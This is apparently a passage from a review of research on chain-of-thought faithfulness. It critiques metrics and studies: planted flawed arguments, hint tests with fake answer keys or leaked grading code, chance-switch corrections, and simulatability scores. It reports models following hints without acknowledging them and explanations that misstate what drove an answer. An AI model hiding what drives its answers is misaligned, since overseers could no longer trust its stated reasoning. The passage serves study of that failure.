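Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. Their starting point was the same measure turned round: *unfaithfulness* is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. These are some of their results on ARC (Easy):

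| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 22.8% | 22.8% | 100.0% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.4% | 72.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.5% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.4% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

For the Llama models, the unfaithfulness score is almost another measure of accuracy. The smallest Pythia model gets the worst possible score for a different reason. It performs no better than guessing and appears to choose the same letter regardless of the question. On TruthfulQA, where the original files always list the correct answer first, this model was 100% accurate without reasoning. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%.

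To allow for such habits, they divided the score by a second one:

normalised unfaithfulness = (share with the same answer with and without reasoning) / (share with the same letter after shuffling the options)

For the denominator, the model answers both times without reasoning. After this correction, the small models no longer looked highly unfaithful, and the V-shaped relation between size and unfaithfulness in the Pythia family became much shallower. Llama 2 still became less faithful with size. But across models and tasks, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% in the original score (R² = 0.025).

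Some of that correlation probably comes from the formula itself. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions, with or without reasoning, and guesses at random on the rest. Its answers with and without reasoning match on k + (1 − k)/4 of the questions, which is also its accuracy. If the options are shuffled at random, it chooses the same letter a quarter of the time, because a known answer is equally likely to land on any letter and the model guesses afresh on the rest. The normalised score divides the first rate by the second, so it is four times the accuracy. A model that always chooses A scores 1, which is also four times its accuracy of 25%. The scores of these models range from 1 to 4 even though reasoning makes no difference to any of them.

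As Bentham and colleagues intended, the normalisation gives the same score to a model that always picks the same letter and a model that guesses at random. They consider the normalised score a more accurate measure of faithfulness than the original. But they argue that its correlation with accuracy, and the sensitivity of such scores to the order of the options, are reasons to be wary of using changed answers to measure faithfulness at all. They also tried ordering the options differently with reasoning than without it. The score then correlated even more closely with accuracy (R² = 0.862), and a changed answer could be due to either the new order or the reasoning.

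Accuracy also affects tests that start from human judgements. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined chains of thought that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful ones ended in a wrong answer. Predicting "unfaithful" whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.696, which matched or beat every metric designed for the purpose. Only a language model prompted to act as a judge did better, with an AUC of 0.782.

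The results changed when right and wrong answers were analyzed separately. Among right answers, the metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge 0.830. Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, and the judge fell to 0.679. A detector could therefore look useful on the whole dataset mainly because it detects errors. The human labels may also conflate error with unfaithfulness, since a chain with a visible mistake is easy to mark as a bad explanation. But the two are far from equivalent, since the 0.696 implies that about 30% of the faithful chains also ended in wrong answers.

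### Planting a wrong argument

Replacing a model's reasoning with an argument for a particular wrong answer is a more informative test than deleting the reasoning, because the researcher knows which answer should follow. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) built 7,186 such arguments for seven tasks. Each argument contains a subtle flaw and leads to one incorrect conclusion. The researchers inserted the argument at the start of the model's own reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with a run without the argument.

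A model passes on a question if its output is consistent from the reasoning to the final answer, both ordinarily and after the insertion, and the insertion changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. An output that contains a reversal counts as consistent only if it includes an explanation of what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. Han and colleagues call an unexplained reversal a silent correction.

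They exclude every pair in which the model had already reached the planted conclusion by itself. Suppose the right answer is B, the planted argument supports C, and the model's ordinary reasoning also ended at C. If it still answers C after the insertion, it may have followed the argument or ignored it. If it switches to B, something other than the argument's conclusion must have moved it. Neither result is informative, so Han and colleagues use only pairs with a contrast, and they report the share of questions on which there was one. These are the averages over 12 open models for five of the tasks:

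| Task | Questions with a contrast | Passed, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 63% | 24% |
| Mathematics | 87% | 28% |
| Logic | 74% | 58% |
| Legal decisions | 75% | 70% |
| Paper review | 47% | 58% |

The exclusion uses only the ordinary run, so it avoids selecting on the outcome of the intervention, but it reintroduces accuracy as a confounder. Paper review has two possible answers, accept or reject, and the planted argument always supports the wrong one. Leaving aside reasoning that reaches no conclusion, the planted argument contrasts with the model's ordinary reasoning only when that reasoning was right. On two-option tasks, the exclusion is therefore nearly the same as correct-only filtering and makes models just as difficult to compare. Qwen3-32B passed on 91% of its contrasting paper reviews and gpt-oss-120b on 71%, but contrasts made up 39% of the reviews for Qwen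 and 63% for gpt-oss, so the two pass rates describe different sets of papers. Han and colleagues warn readers to consider the two columns together.

The scoring rule also confounds faithfulness with ability. Under the published formula, a model fails the third condition if it notices the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. That seems harsh, since the written reasoning would accurately record why the model kept its answer. In practice, this condition caused fewer failures than inconsistency after the insertion did. Han and colleagues suggest that silent corrections are common in code and mathematics because a local error must be corrected before the solution can work.

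Han and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and faithfulness after removing the average differences between models and between tasks. The remaining correlation was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31). This is compatible with the correlation Bentham and colleagues found, which comes mostly from the kind of difference that Han and colleagues removed and is based on another measure. The result suggests that a test's scores need not rise and fall with accuracy if the test predicts a particular answer and compares only contrasting cases.

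Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model after different kinds of training. In MiMo-7B, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46%, while the share of contrasting questions barely changed (74% and 72%). In Olmo-3-7B, the pass rate fell from 61% to 51%. The similar shares make these comparisons fairer than most, although the contrasting questions themselves may differ between versions. Han and colleagues propose that current reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and tidy formatting, but not consistency between a model's answer and its reasoning.

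### Learning to skip the written step

Training data can produce unfaithful reasoning even when nobody rewards it. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026), small transformers learn arithmetic problems with one written step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 is −1, which wraps around to 96 in arithmetic modulo 97. The model can get there by subtracting 19 from the 18 it has just written, or by recomputing everything from the original problem. To see which it does, Wang and colleagues replace the 18 with a random number, such as 30. A model that uses its written step should now answer 11, while one that ignores it will still answer 96.

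Some of the training examples had a number in the problem or in the written step replaced with a random one. The final answer was always the correct answer to the original problem. If the written step is often wrong and the problem rarely is, the model can predict the answer better from the problem, so training favors ignoring the step.

The models used the written step almost perfectly until its noise reached a critical level, which depended on how noisy the problems were. As noise rose past that level, changing the step changed their answers less often. At low noise, the models kept using the written step even when skipping it would have predicted the answers slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since answering from the written step takes one operation and answering from the problem takes two. In line with this, models trained on problems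 with three operations were less prone to skip the step.

At moderate noise, a model first learned to use its written step and later learned to skip it. Its predictions were less certain between these two stages, apparently because the two sources of information sometimes conflicted. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an early form of self-checking.

In this experiment, the model has learned not to rely on a written step that is often wrong, which makes its answers more accurate and its reasoning less faithful. Researchers can separate accuracy from faithfulness here because they know which answer each altered step implies, and a guess among 97 possible answers will rarely match it.

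The study also gives two definitions of faithfulness, one of which builds in accuracy by counting a chain as faithful only if both the written step and the answer are correct. Suppose a model writes 17 − 19 instead of 18 − 19 and then answers 95. This definition would not count the chain as faithful, even though 95 follows from the wrong step and the chain is therefore a good account of how the model went wrong. Wang and colleagues treat this definition as the weaker one, and their main measure of inconsistency counts only chains in which a wrong step leads to a right answer.

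### Switches that the hint did not cause

Researchers use hint tests to detect incomplete reasoning. These tests seem to avoid the problem of accuracy because the researcher knows what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a fake answer key and leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the six kinds of hint in 2025, had found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

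Young argues, correctly, that mistakes in the official answers do not affect such figures, because whether a model mentions a hint does not depend on which option is correct. But whether a hint *caused* a switch depends on how stable the model's answer was. His 41,832 runs work out at seven for each question and model, one without a hint and one with each of six kinds of hint. A single run without a hint cannot show how often the answer would have changed anyway, and reasoning that omits a hint is not unfaithful if the hint had no effect.

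Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Luo and colleagues write the corrected score as

score = min(v/α, 1)

where v is the share of switches to the hinted option in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and α allows for switches that would have happened by chance. The value of α follows from an assumption about where random switches go.

1. Take questions with n options on which the model's answer without the hint differs from the hinted option. Let p be the share that switch to the hinted option when the researcher adds the hint, and q the share that switch to one of the n − 2 others.
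2. The hint gives no reason to switch to those others, so treat all of q as random.
3. Assume that random switches are equally likely to land on any option. Then each of the others receives q/(n − 2), and so does the hinted option.
4. The share of switches to the hinted option that the hint really caused is therefore α = 1 − q/((n − 2)p).
5. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint only when it had an effect, v equals α times the true rate of acknowledgement, so dividing by α recovers that rate.

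Suppose that on 1,000 four-option questions, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 80 switch to the other two options combined. Chance then accounts for about 40 of the 200, so α is 0.8. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of the 200 cases, the raw rate is 30% and the corrected rate is 30% / 0.8 = 37.5%.

The correction fails when hints have little effect. Luo and colleagues told two models to ignore any opinion that the user expressed. The score fell from 0.225 to 0.019 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.120 to zero for Gemma-4-12B, which suggests a large loss of faithfulness, but another measure rose. The correlation between how much each part of the question influenced the answer and how often the explanation credited it increased from 0.27 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.57 for Gemma, although the confidence intervals overlap. The remaining switches may have been mostly random,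 in which case a faithful explanation would not attribute them to the hint. Or the models may have followed some hints without mentioning them. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it is zero for any α when no chain mentions the hint.

The assumption that random switches are spread evenly across the options is also doubtful, particularly on hard questions. A model that has ruled out two of four options will waver between the remaining two. The correction then underestimates how often the model would switch to the hinted option by chance if that option is one of the two, and overestimates it otherwise. A hint can also decide between two options that the model found nearly equal. The written reasoning may then accurately describe what made the options close and omit only the hint's small influence. A lower score on hard questions could come from any of these effects, so it would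 not by itself show that models become less honest as questions get harder.

A chain that fails the hint test by not mentioning the hint may still have influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a check that replaces the whole text of such a chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This tests for a different failure, since a chain can influence the answer and still omit the hint. The check also has the same weaknesses as the removal test. A model that answers inconsistently may change its answer when any text is removed, and the answer will stay the same if the hint alone determines it.

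### Correct and incorrect hints

The assumption about random switches is least plausible when the hint is correct. A correct hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and a fairly capable model reconsidering such a question often finds the right answer without the hint. Its random switches are therefore concentrated on the hinted option.

The invented example below uses 100 four-option questions that a model first answered wrongly. In a second run without a hint, 20 answers would change to the correct option and 4 to each of the two remaining incorrect options. Whether the hint is correct or incorrect, the model's reasoning acknowledges it in half of the switches that the hint causes.

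| | Correct hint | Incorrect hint |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted option | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, switches by chance | 20 | 4 |
| Switches to the other two options | 8 | 24 |
| Switches that acknowledge the hint | 15 | 13 |
| Corrected score | 33% | 72% |
| True rate of acknowledgement | 50% | 50% |

The formula estimates 4 chance switches for the correct hint when there were 20, and 12 for the incorrect hint when there were 4. As a result, the model's scores for the two hints are almost 40 points apart, even though it is equally likely to acknowledge using either one. This error should produce smaller gaps in real tests, because most incorrect hints accompany questions that the model first got right.

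A replication from August 2026 found a gap in this direction in all thirty models it covered, with a median of 34 points in the corrected score. The models followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones, and when they did follow an incorrect hint, their reasoning was more likely to acknowledge it. To see how much of the gap was due to chance, the replication took the questions each model had got wrong, reran them five times without a hint, and dropped the roughly 41% that the model answered correctly at least once. The median fell to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap.

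The scoring rule also explains part of the gap. To count as faithful, a chain had to both mention the hint and depend on it. When the hint is correct, a model can mention it and then argue soundly for the same answer, which makes it hard to judge whether the chain depends on the hint. Counting every chain that mentioned the hint as faithful reduced the original gap to about 21 points. The data for correct hints are also limited, with between 11 and 83 GPQA questions per model, because capable models make few errors that a hint could correct.

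Much of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in the reasoning. A correct hint can prompt a model to find a valid argument, and the chain of thought then reads like an independent solution. No valid argument supports an incorrect hint, so the model has to rely on the hint openly or write something false. Young cites an even larger difference from Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

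Researchers therefore need a separate baseline for each kind of hint, measured as how often the model switches to the hinted option when they rerun the question without a hint. A single score over correct and incorrect hints depends on the model's accuracy, because accuracy changes the proportion of each kind. If hints point to options at random and a model is right on 90% of four-option questions, about 3% of the hints that could change its answer are correct, compared with 17% for a model that is right on 50%. If both models score 40% on correct hints and 70% on incorrect ones, and follow both kinds equally often, the first would score about 69% overall and the second about 65%, even though their scores on each kind of hint are the same.

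The result also depends on the method used to judge the chains. The replication could not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1, partly because a newer judge model rated the same reasoning as far more faithful than an older one did. In Young's data, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

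Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests and searches for reasoning errors depend on weaknesses that disappear as models improve. The August replication suggests models have not yet outgrown their weakness to hints, since every model still followed some incorrect ones. Mayne and colleagues also propose a test that does not require the model to fail, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions.

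In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then reads about another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, and guesses what the first model will say. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The *normalised simulatability gain* is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

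If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The predictor's target is the model's own answer, as in the restaurant-review benchmark, so a model that relies on false assumptions about heart disease can still score 1 if its explanations describe those assumptions well enough for the predictor to predict every answer.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the models' explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. To test whether any sensible explanation would help by teaching the predictor about the task, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other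 models lack.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the four men.

Unreliability still limits this measure because each model answered each question only once. If a model's answer is a coin toss on 10% of the questions, no predictor can be right more than 95% of the time, and with a starting accuracy of 80% the highest possible NSG is 0.75. Weak models may therefore get low scores because their answers are erratic as well as because their explanations are poor. Highly misleading explanations were twice as common for Qwen 3 0.6B as for the 32-billion-parameter version (15.1% and 7.4%). Random answers could account for some of that difference,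 and running each question several times would show how much.

An explanation can also improve predictions while omitting an important factor, if that factor seldom matters in the questions tested. Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. The explanations made predictions worse for Gemma-4-12B, with an NSG of −0.19, while the NSG of −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B was within the margin of error. They had chosen those questions because they expected the explanations to leave out the hint, whereas Mayne and colleagues sampled theirs from ordinary datasets. An explanation can describe fairly well how a model usually reaches its answers but still be misleading in cases where an unusual factor determines the answer.
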